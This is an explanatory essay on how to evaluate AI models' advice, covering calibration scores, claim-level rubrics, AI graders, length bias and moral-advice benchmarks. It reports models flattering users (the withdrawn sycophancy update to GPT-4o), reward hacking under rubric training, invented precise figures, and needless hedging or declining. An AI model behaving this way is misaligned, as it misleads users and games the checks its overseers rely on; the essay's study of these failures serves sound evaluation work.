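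These are averages, and a single renovation can mislead. If the work takes exactly 20 weeks, the one-week range scores 1.0 and the honest range scores 9.8. The one-week range would beat the honest one in about a quarter of renovations, so the evaluator needs many questions. Each score is also in the units of its question, so an evaluator can't average scores in weeks with scores in dollars. One solution is to divide each score by the score of a simple alternative, such as the usual range for similar projects.

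*FinBench* (2026) applies the interval score to 80% forecasts of financial returns, describing wide ranges as "cowardice" and narrow ranges that miss as "recklessness". *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same score to rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and measures in powers of ten to solve the problem of units. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped, as GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% and 64% when they asked for 99%.

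Epstein and colleagues then measured how far the ranges missed on 500 questions with known answers, and widened every range on 500 new questions by the amount needed to contain 99% of the earlier answers. The widened ranges contained close to 99% of the new answers, and the interval score fell by more than half despite the extra width. The main tests used small models that companies have since replaced, so the 65% is weak evidence about current assistants, but an evaluator can use the same method to measure how much wider an assistant's ranges should be.

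### Scoring written advice claim by claim

Most advice is prose, with few stated probabilities and often several claims in a sentence. To score it, an evaluator can split the answer into checkable claims and judge how confident the assistant would sound to a reader about each. They can then check whether the evidence supports each detail and give credit only for supported details that help with the decision.

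Suppose the couple are renting a flat during the renovation and ask when to end the lease. The table shows the scores for four claims from an assistant's answer. A detail scores 1 point if it is useful and the evidence supports it, 0 if it is supported but doesn't help, and −1 if it is unsupported.

| Claim | What a reader would infer | What the evidence supports | Useful? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
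| "The work will take 141 days." | Almost certain, to within a few days | About 20 weeks, probably 15 to 25 | Yes | −1 |
| "You'll need a permit to move that wall." | Almost certain | The town's rules require one | Yes | 1 |
| "Cabinets usually take eight to ten weeks to arrive." | Likely, with exceptions | The supplier gives the same range | Yes | 1 |
| "The average kitchen here is 14.2 square metres." | Exact | A housing survey gives this figure | No | 0 |

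The evaluator would score the advice on when to end the lease separately, by its expected result for the couple.

Splitting sentences into single claims matters because one sentence can contain both sound and invented details. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the accuracy of biographies they wrote. The average gap was 9 to 23 percentage points for single claims, depending on the model, and 28 to 48 points for whole sentences. A sentence with three independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, has a 73% chance of being fully correct, which is easy to overlook when judging the sentence as a whole.

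The evaluator can find the confidence a reader would infer by asking people who haven't seen the evidence, or by building a dictionary of hedging phrases. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one method. A language model uses each phrase in 20 sentences whose truth nobody can check, and evaluators rate how confident each sentence sounds. Because they can't judge the facts, their ratings should reflect only the wording.

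But readers interpret the same word differently, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggests recording the spread of their interpretations instead of a simple average. Suppose half of readers take "probably" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 90%, and claims made with it are true 75% of the time. The average interpretation is right, with a Brier score of 0.1875. But every reader is off by 15 points, so the average score across readers is 0.1875 + 0.15² = 0.21. An assistant that said "about 75%" would avoid this extra error.

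If the reference answer is "30 September", a grader may mark "in the autumn" wrong although it is true. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) warns that comparison with reference answers can miss correct but less specific ones, while AI graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. The grader therefore needs to see the evidence and be told to accept any less specific statement that the evidence supports. As when judging a decision, it should consider only the evidence available when the answer was given, even if an estimate of 141 days turns out to be right.

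An evaluator can test whether a detail helps by changing it to other plausible values and seeing whether the best decision changes. If a new boiler costs 2,400 dollars, it pays for itself in 8 years with savings of 300 dollars a year and in 7.7 years with savings of 312. Hardly anyone would decide differently, so the extra precision deserves no credit even if it is accurate. An exact date does help tenants who must give notice on the first of a month, because a difference of a few days could cost them another month's rent.

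### What to do with doubtful details

An assistant that isn't sure of a detail can often give a less specific version instead of leaving it out. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps each claim, makes it less specific or deletes it, depending on how well the evidence supports it. Their score gives 1 point for a specific claim that the evidence supports, 0.6 for a less specific one, 0 for a deleted claim and −1 for any unsupported claim that remains. They averaged the score over 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions.

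| Treatment of the answers | Average score | Remaining claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 0.846 | 92.3% |
| Whole answer withheld if doubtful | 0.607 | 98.3% |
| Doubtful claims deleted | 0.902 | 98.8% |
| Doubtful claims made less specific or deleted | 0.913 | 98.7% |

Withholding whole answers made the remaining claims more reliable but removed too much sound advice. Most of the improvement came from deleting doubtful claims, and allowing less specific versions of them added only 0.011. That option might matter more for advice, where a rough figure for cost or duration is often essential.

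The points also determine how much risk an assistant should take. "About 20 weeks" earns 0.6 points if the evidence certainly supports it. An exact figure that has probability f of being supported has an expected score of f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1, which is greater than 0.6 when f exceeds 0.8. So the assistant scores higher on average by giving the exact figure, even when there is nearly a one in five chance that the evidence doesn't support it. If an unsupported claim lost 3 points instead of 1, f would have to exceed 0.9. An evaluator could also give full credit for the most specific version that the evidence supports, which would remove the reason to take this risk.

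Huang and colleagues' score doesn't depend on whether a claim is useful, so an assistant could raise its average by adding safe, irrelevant facts like the size of the average kitchen. The same padding would improve an average Brier score. The evaluator can prevent this by listing in advance the facts that matter to the decision, scoring only those, and deducting points for any false claim outside the list.

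Two assistants may also balance detail and accuracy differently. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how much supported information answers contain at the same level of accuracy. An evaluator could ask both assistants for answers that are at least 90% correct and see which gives more useful detail. The evaluator would have to check that the answers meet the target, since the study found that models often missed such targets when simply told to meet them.

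### Rubric items that reward numbers

A rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each, can bring back false precision if one criterion is "gives specific figures". The harm grows when developers also use the rubric for training. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to give business advice, with rewards from an AI grader that applied a safety check and ten yes-or-no quality criteria. Failing the safety check reduced the rubric score to zero, and otherwise each criterion was worth a tenth of it. If one criterion had rewarded numbers, the model could have gained that tenth by inventing some. Training does reinforce unwanted behavior when the rewards leave room for it. In early runs, before the researchers added a penalty for length, the model's reasoning grew so long that its output broke down.

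Each of these common criteria has an easy shortcut, which a more careful version can close:

| Criterion | Shortcut | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives specific figures | Invent them | Gives a source or calculation for each figure that affects the decision, and rounds it to match |
| Includes a timeline | Put exact dates on guesses | Gives dates where a rule or deadline fixes them, and ranges elsewhere |
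| Acknowledges uncertainty | Add a disclaimer to everything | Names the uncertain fact and explains how it could change the advice |
| Recommends professional help | Add "consult an expert" to everything | Explains whom to ask, what to ask and how soon, where the case calls for it |

Before using a rubric, an evaluator can test it by changing "about 300 dollars" to "312.40 dollars" in a set of answers, without adding any evidence, and grading both versions. If the average score rises, the rubric rewards false precision. The evaluator can also add an empty disclaimer to the same answers to check whether the rubric rewards needless hedging.

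### Testing for excessive hedging

Penalties for errors can make an assistant too cautious. Squared error also penalizes excess caution if the evaluator includes questions with well-established answers. An assistant that expresses 70% confidence in claims that are true 98% of the time has an average squared error of about 0.098, compared with 0.020 if it had said 98%.

When an assistant gives no probabilities, the evaluator can compare the accuracy of its hedged and unhedged claims. Suppose two assistants each make 100 claims, of which 80 are true. The first hedges 90, of which 72 are true, and 8 of its other 10 are true. Its claims are 80% accurate with or without a hedge, so the hedges don't help users tell which claims are true. The second hedges only 30, of which 15 are true, and 65 of its other 70 are true. Its unhedged claims are about 93% accurate and its hedged claims 50%, so users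 know to check the hedged ones.

Counting hedges alone would not show how much better the second assistant's hedges are. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) argues for reporting how often a model hedges and how often it is confidently wrong, alongside its accuracy. A change in instructions can reduce one of these failures by increasing the other, without adding to the model's knowledge.

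Other researchers combine answering and declining into one number. *KARL* (2026) uses a reliability score that falls when a model answers too often and makes errors, and also when it declines too often and gives few right answers. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) scores the two abilities separately and takes their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A model that scores 0.9 for answering and 0.1 for declining gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. A single number is convenient for ranking models, but it fixes how heavily errors count relative to refusals, and that weighting may not suit the advice in question.

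All these measures depend on what counts as declining. For one of Moon's models, an AI grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an explicit statement of abstention in the first sentence counted 1%. Declining is harder to identify in advice, because "see a doctor today" may be the right recommendation, and the assistant may need to ask about the user's income before it can recommend anything. An evaluator should count a reply as declining only if it leaves the user without a next step that the assistant could have given, and should have people check a sample of those decisions.

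## What ratings by users, experts and AI graders capture

Claim-by-claim scoring can show that an answer is accurate, but not that it is clear, tactful or suited to the person who asked. To assess those qualities, evaluators need ratings from users, people with relevant experience, or AI graders (language models that score another model's answers). These ratings are quick to collect and easy to average, but they record how good the advice seems to the rater, who can overestimate it.

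Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. One reader, a 44-year-old man, secretly receives 25,000 dollars a month from a trust fund. His spouse, a doctor who works long hours, believes he is a consultant, and he asks whether to tell the truth. GPT-4 encouraged him to, because the secret had kept his spouse from making informed choices about their life together. An evaluator could rate that reply in several ways:

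| Method | What the rater does | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Scores the reply, say from 1 to 7 for usefulness | How good the reply seems on each quality | Small differences, because some raters are harsher than others |
| Blind comparison | Chooses between GPT-4's reply and Appiah's without knowing who wrote which | Slight preferences | Whether either reply is any good |
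| Expert rubric | Checks the reply against a list, such as whether it considers the spouse's long hours | Whether the reply contains what experts think matters | Anything the experts left off the list |
| AI grader | Applies any of these methods to thousands of replies | The same things, at much lower cost | Mistakes that the grader shares with the model it is grading |

With any of these methods, the rater sees only the reply, and not how the spouse takes the news.

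### Scales, comparisons and labels

Rating replies separately and choosing between them can appear to give different results. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports the full results of the same comparison, with 187 online participants, business students, ethics scholars and clergy. The researchers had given GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing, so the two sets of replies were similar in style and length. On a 7-point scale, people rated the AI's advice 0.11 points more useful, a difference that could easily be chance. When other participants chose between the two replies, they preferred the AI's 57% of the time, which was statistically significant.

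These results are compatible. If the ratings of each source follow a normal curve and their averages differ by d standard deviations, someone comparing one reply from each source will prefer the better-rated source with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. The observed difference of 0.08 standard deviations predicts a 52% preference, and the top of its confidence interval, 0.30, predicts 58%. Comparisons detect small preferences more easily because the same person judges both replies, so differences in how harshly people rate cancel out. But only the rating scale could show that the experts thought the advice fairly useful, at just under 5 out of 7.

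Online participants chose the AI's reply 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the business students 51.3%. The experts' figure comes from 110 choices by 11 people, which is too few to tell whether experts judge this advice differently from anyone else.

Labels also affect ratings. In a second experiment with 642 people, 53.2% preferred Appiah's advice when labels named the sources, and 46.3% preferred it without labels. Another group, who saw only the dilemmas, said they would rather hear from a human expert 72.6% of the time. Meincke and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's advice reduced people's aversion to it. That is plausible, but the group that saw only the dilemmas was asked which source they would want, while the others were asked which advice was more useful. Evaluators should hide the source when judging the advice itself, but show it when predicting how users will react,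 since users know they are talking to an AI.

### More advice can pass for better advice

In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) gave 8,693 adults advice from earlier players of a game and then had them play it. Participants wrongly believed that advice from the best players had helped them more, although they didn't know how well their advisors had played. The best players had given more advice, and the researchers conclude that participants apparently mistook quantity for quality. An evaluator who had only asked participants how much the advice helped would have ranked the advisors wrongly. The researchers could detect the mistake by comparing game scores, but most personal decisions have no such score.

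Quantity may also have influenced the expert ratings in *When AI Gives Advice*. In its first study, 161 people compared replies to 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a subreddit about self-discipline. The raters were mostly teachers, coaches, counsellors and human resources staff. The researchers call them experts but acknowledge that the term may not strictly apply. For each post, the raters saw four unlabelled replies: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 on its likely effectiveness, clarity and thoroughness, supportiveness, fit to the person, and focus on pleasing over objective guidance, and on whether they would seek advice from the same source again. They also ranked the four replies separately by overall effectiveness and long-term benefit.

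GPT-4o and GPT-5 both beat the top-voted comments. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. The researchers take this as a sign that progress on general benchmarks doesn't necessarily produce better advice. The rankings are weaker evidence for this, because the two models were about level for overall effectiveness, and GPT-4o's lead for long-term benefit could be due to chance.

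The second study asked 49 similar raters to compare edited versions of GPT-4o's replies and the top-voted comments. The original comments averaged 113 words. When a model looked for gaps in the comments and filled them, the average rose to 317 words, and raters ranked these versions best overall. When the model followed suggestions from the first study's raters, the comments averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer versions may have been better because they filled real gaps, or they may have benefited from the same mistake as the best players' advice. When asked about long-term benefit, raters put the edited GPT-4o replies first, so the wording of the question can change which advice ranks highest. Neither study followed anyone who used the advice.

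### When raters prefer an AI's moral advice

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also compared an AI with The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

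This result doesn't establish that GPT-4o's advice was more moral or more correct. The raters had no answer key, so a high score for correctness means they found the answer convincing or already agreed with it. If an ethicist notices something most people overlook, the advice may score worse for being unusual. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah had a similar explanation for GPT-4's results in Terwiesch and Meincke's experiment, namely that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". The same may be true of GPT-4o. A rubric that gave credit for noticing relevant considerations, whatever the verdict, would reduce this problem. The ratings also don't show that anyone would act on the advice, or that the people who wrote the letters would have found it useful. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns during training, as Meincke and colleagues point out.

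Wording could explain part of the difference. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah. An earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), had 299 US adults rate moral explanations without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher than those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes this to style. But style probably isn't the whole explanation, since Meincke and colleagues found a small preference for the AI even after matching its style to Appiah's.

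### Users can prefer the advice that serves them worse

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people. Unlike the comparisons with The Ethicist, two of the experiments had an outside judgment to compare the advice with. In these two, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the readers. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

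In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as ["reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable"] or as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming replies compared with the critical ones, in points on 7-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, label varied | Real conflict, live chat |
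|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing one's behaviour, fell by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Yet participants rated the affirming replies as better. Neither a warm tone nor a label saying the reply came from an AI changed the effect on their judgment, although people rated replies with that label lower.

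If we accept the Reddit readers' verdicts, users preferred the worse advice in the imagined conflicts. The live chats are harder to interpret because nobody had established who was in the wrong. The critical model condemned people whatever they had done, and some of them may have owed no apology. The experiments also had no neutral model for comparison, since the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between the effects of affirming and critical advice, not how far each moved people from what they would have thought without advice.

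### How user approval contributed to a withdrawn update

Developers also use ratings to train models, so a preference for flattery can change the advice that everyone gets. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o that April added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28, because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

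OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Made-up numbers show how adding approval to the reward can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.80 for quality and 0.60 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.72 and 0.85. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the rewards are

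- candid: 0.80(1 − w) + 0.60w = 0.80 − 0.20w
- flattering: 0.72(1 − w) + 0.85w = 0.72 + 0.13w

The flattering answer earns more once w exceeds 0.08/0.33, or about 24%. Neither answer has changed, but training now favours the worse one.

Ratings also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the new model. Automated test results looked good too, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over testers' concerns, even when test results and user ratings are good. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the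 company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Checking an AI grader against experts

Experts can judge things that users can't, such as whether a symptom needs urgent care, but paying them to read every answer is too expensive. Instead, they can write rubrics for an AI grader to apply, as in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. GPT-4.1 checks whether each answer meets the criteria.

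Before trusting such a grader, an evaluator should compare its decisions with those of experts and measure how well the experts agree with each other. HealthBench includes 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians each decided whether an answer met a criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026) used these cases to test a different grader, Gemma-4-31B. It measured agreement with macro F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The grader scored 0.698 against individual physicians, and the physicians scored 0.672 against each other.

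A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. Suppose each physician independently gives the profession's majority view on 85% of criteria. Two physicians will then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them, while a grader that always gives the majority view will agree with each physician on 85%. This would be true even where the majority is wrong. The low agreement between physicians also means many of these decisions are debatable, so a small difference between two models' scores may mean little.

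Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B graded more leniently than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a specific conversation, and that the gap varied with the type of criterion. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct for the gap, and evaluators should compare models only on scores from the same grader.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers get the same mark. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

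kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 91% of answers and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, meaning they reach only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested for answers that offer comfort in place of help, such as telling someone who has lost their job and has two months of savings to take time to process it, without mentioning unemployment benefits. In their "deletion test", a rater mentally removes every purely supportive sentence and judges whether a complete answer remains. Two outside raters applied the test to 191 answers. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.79. Agreement between their average scores and the average of two AI graders was only 0.49. The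 same AI graders did better (0.72) at judging whether an answer dealt with a hard fact, such as a missed deadline. An AI grader can therefore be reliable for one criterion but not for another in the same rubric.

Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-4o to measure how often models affirm users. It could reliably distinguish explicit approval from explicit disapproval, but not implicit approval from neutral answers. They excluded implicit approval and neutral answers from their main results, which left 885 of 3,027 general requests for advice for the median model. The overall pattern was the same when they included those answers.

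### Testing for length and style

AI graders, like people, may favour long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which GPT-4, asked to choose between answers, tended to pick the longer one even when the quality was comparable. A detailed rubric can help reduce this bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that all six AI graders it tested gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, but apparently because those answers met more criteria. One group of models wrote answers about 2.3 times as long as another's, but the two groups' average scores were almost the same (0.868 and 0.875).

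The problem can return when developers train on a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's answers to HealthBench questions grew to 1.7 times their original length during training. In another test, longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with criteria that required something to be absent. If most criteria reward inclusion, adding material is an obvious way to score higher, but it also creates more opportunities for error. The study doesn't prove that the rubrics caused the growth.

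HealthBench Professional, a newer test which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 requests from clinicians, subtracts points for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = original score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The report also applies this length adjustment to HealthBench Hard, a harder set of questions, taking off 7.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 extra characters. The adjustment reverses the order of KMed-31B, a medical model, and GPT-5.6-sol. The unadjusted scores below are calculated from the adjusted ones.

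| | KMed-31B | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | about 4,100 | about 1,700 |
| Original score | about 41.7 | about 38.9 |
| Adjusted score | 25.3 | 41.2 |

Any length penalty above about 1.2 points per 1,000 characters would reverse the order of these two models. Too large a penalty could reward answers that leave out something the patient needs, and developers can also tailor answers to the formula. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose shortest answers, under 2,000 characters, scored worst because they omitted required content. Its developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which alone reduces the deduction by 4.7 points under HealthBench Professional's smaller penalty.

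A more direct test is to take a sample of answers, pad them with sentences that add no information, and grade both versions. If the padded answers score higher, the grader is rewarding length. The evaluator can test for style in the same way, by adding compliments or headings or by making a blunt answer warmer without changing its content. Both versions should get the same marks on factual criteria, although their marks for tone may reasonably differ. In a blind comparison, the evaluator should also swap the order of the two answers, in case the grader favours whichever comes first.

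### Rubrics for everyday advice

Several benchmarks from 2026 apply HealthBench's approach to other kinds of advice. *HelpBench* has a rubric for each of 450 questions about privacy, safety and security. Its AI grader's scores correlated with the researchers' own at 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on criteria about delivery, such as tone and relevance. The researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions to improve this match, so the match may be somewhat weaker on new questions. The correlation also wouldn't reveal whether the grader is consistently too generous.

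The 18 models that *HelpBench* tested scored 82% on average, but one in ten answers scored below 65%, and some of these contained harmful advice. The scoring can make bad answers look better than they are. For a question about Tor, software that hides what people do online, the factual criteria give 13 points for including correct information and 8 for avoiding two false statements. An answer with no relevant information would score 8/21 (38%) on these criteria because it avoids both false statements. An answer that included all the correct information but also the worse of the two false statements would lose only 5 points and score 16/21 (76%).

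Other rubrics treat some failures as decisive. *ShiJianBench* (2026), which tests investment advice, fails an advisor outright for promising guaranteed returns or making up facts about a product. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, gives no credit to answers that meet too few of their 30 criteria. This kind of scoring suits advice in which one serious omission or error can outweigh many good points.

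Everyday requests also have more than one good answer. *LifeSearch* (2026) tests research for everyday life and work using 4,014 expert-written criteria, about 20 per task. For recommendations, it checks whether an answer compares the options well and respects the user's limits, and it keeps matters of taste optional. Ariel and Laban cover nine areas, including money, careers, housing and parenting. When the user's plan conflicted with a hard fact, up to 38% of a model's answers offered comfort instead of help. When the user mainly wanted comfort, up to 42% offered unrequested solutions. The researchers wrote all 230 scenarios, so these rates don't show how often these mistakes happen in real conversations.

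### The case for asking people

Only the person asking can say whether they understood the answer, whether it addressed their actual worry, and whether it hurt them. Terwiesch and Meincke argue that most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution, so evaluators should measure how useful the advice seems to the person facing the dilemma. Ideally, they would have asked the people who wrote to The Ethicist, but the letters were anonymous, so they asked raters to imagine facing the dilemmas themselves.

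Clarity and tact also affect whether good advice helps. *When AI Gives Advice* cites research suggesting that people are more likely to follow advice they expect to work, and more willing to engage with an advisor who treats them with respect. Human ratings are particularly useful for judging these qualities because *HelpBench*'s grader agreed with experts less on delivery than on facts.

Users' overall preferences can also reflect the substance of advice. Ariel and Laban found that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models, were less likely to offer comfort in place of help (a rank correlation of −0.71 across 15 models). This suggests that users don't always reward empty reassurance, though more capable models may simply do better on both measures. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something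 went wrong.

Specific questions make better use of what users know than a single overall rating. An evaluator could ask what the person thinks the assistant recommended, what they would do next, and which of their circumstances it ignored. If several users misstate the recommendation, the answer was unclear, even if they all rated it 7 out of 7. Users' ratings can't replace checking what the advice changed. In Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, people rated the AI's advice much higher than advice from other people, but donated about the same amount.

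## Scoring moral advice when people disagree about the answer

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to take away his 81-year-old father's car keys. The father has scraped two parked cars this year, but he values his independence and drives his wife to dialysis three times a week. An evaluator can't judge the advice only by how well it serves the son's aims, because other people bear most of the consequences. The outcome won't show whether the advice was good either, because even if the father drove safely for another year, some people would still say his son should have taken the keys.

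Most evaluators have dealt with moral disagreement by collecting people's verdicts and checking whether the model agrees. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer. Evaluators can take that answer from the general public or from ethicists, or they can grade the model's reasoning instead of its verdict.

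### Majorities, ethicists and reasons

Scoring advice by whether most people agree with it is easy and gives no small group authority over everyone else's morals. The main objection is that majorities have been badly wrong, as they were in many societies about slavery. Snoswell and colleagues point out that majority verdicts can also contradict each other, even when each respondent is consistent. Suppose three people consider whether a woman wronged a friend by refusing him a loan. They agree that she wronged him only if she had promised the money and the promise still held.

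| | Did she promise? | Did the promise still hold? | Did she wrong him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An assistant that matched the majority on every question would get full marks for an inconsistent set of answers. But the three majority views can't be inconsistent if more than two thirds of people hold each one. Fewer than a third then reject each view, so at least one consistent person accepts all three. A defender of the public standard can therefore reply that surveys are a reasonable guide where agreement is overwhelming, though this reply doesn't cover the car keys case.

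Ethicists know the arguments and are practiced at spotting bad ones. But they disagree about the major moral theories, and it is hard to show that their verdicts are better than anyone else's without already knowing the right answers. One reply is that their expertise lies mostly in knowing what to consider. If so, they can write the criteria for good reasoning without dictating the conclusion.

Grading the reasoning allows two people to give good advice and still disagree. It also fits the distinction that Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) draw in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* between moral performance (producing appropriate answers) and moral competence (basing those answers on the considerations that matter). There are two objections: careful reasoning can lead to a terrible conclusion, and graders need moral views of their own to decide which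 considerations matter. Snoswell and colleagues answer the first objection by also setting limits on the verdict. They would ask whether a model's verdicts stay within the range that reasonable people accept, whether it justifies them adequately, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

### Whether moral advice can be correct

How much weight an evaluator should give the verdict depends partly on whether moral questions have correct answers, which philosophers have long disputed. Moral realists hold that some moral answers are correct whatever anyone thinks. They point out that most people believe earlier societies failed to see that slavery was wrong, rather than that tastes have since changed. If realists are right, a question can have a correct answer even when people disagree about it, and an evaluator who ignores verdicts may give high marks to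 cruel advice that is well argued.

Other philosophers deny that there are such truths, and some who accept them doubt that an evaluator could establish what they are. They may conclude that evaluators can assess only whether advice is coherent and fits the user's values. This approach keeps a company or a panel of graders from imposing its morals on millions of users. But a user's values can be consistent and still bad. A landlord might see nothing wrong with inventing damage to keep tenants' deposits, and advice on how to do it convincingly would fit his values. A defender of the approach can reply that the tenants' values count too, but that adds a moral standard beyond fit with the user's values.

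The two sides can still agree on much of the scoring. Both would mark down advice that overlooked the dialysis trips or changed when the son rephrased his question. Snoswell and colleagues think moral "ground truth" is generally out of reach except in extreme cases. An evaluator who agrees could score the verdict only when almost no informed person would defend the alternative, as when the son asks whether he may secretly damage the brakes to frighten his father. The evaluator could score the reasoning in every case and report the two scores separately, so readers who reject one standard can still use the other.

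### Ready-made dilemmas and messy stories

A typical test question would be "Your father drives dangerously but values his independence. Should you take his keys?" The question's writer has already picked out the relevant details. A real user might write a page about a quarrel with his sister and mention an important detail, such as dialysis, only once. Snoswell and colleagues compare using such test questions to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Only one of the 69 evaluations they surveyed made models extract the relevant details from raw information, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed to know more.

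In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar and his collaborators tested whether this makes a difference. They asked members of the public and six models to identify the morally relevant features of a story, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach a judgment, and say what else they would want to know. The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets. The second used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, which the researchers edited to remove morally loaded language, and also included answers from professional philosophers.

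About 590 people in each experiment compared pairs of answers. Kilov and colleagues used these comparisons to give each source a score β, with the public's score set at 0. The chance that a source's answer beats the public's is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). The table shows these chances, calculated from the published scores, for identifying the relevant features.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
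| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse at identifying the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. None differed clearly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better at noticing what information was missing. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task, which gives some support to the objection to relying on ethicists. But the judges were ordinary people, who may not recognise better philosophy.

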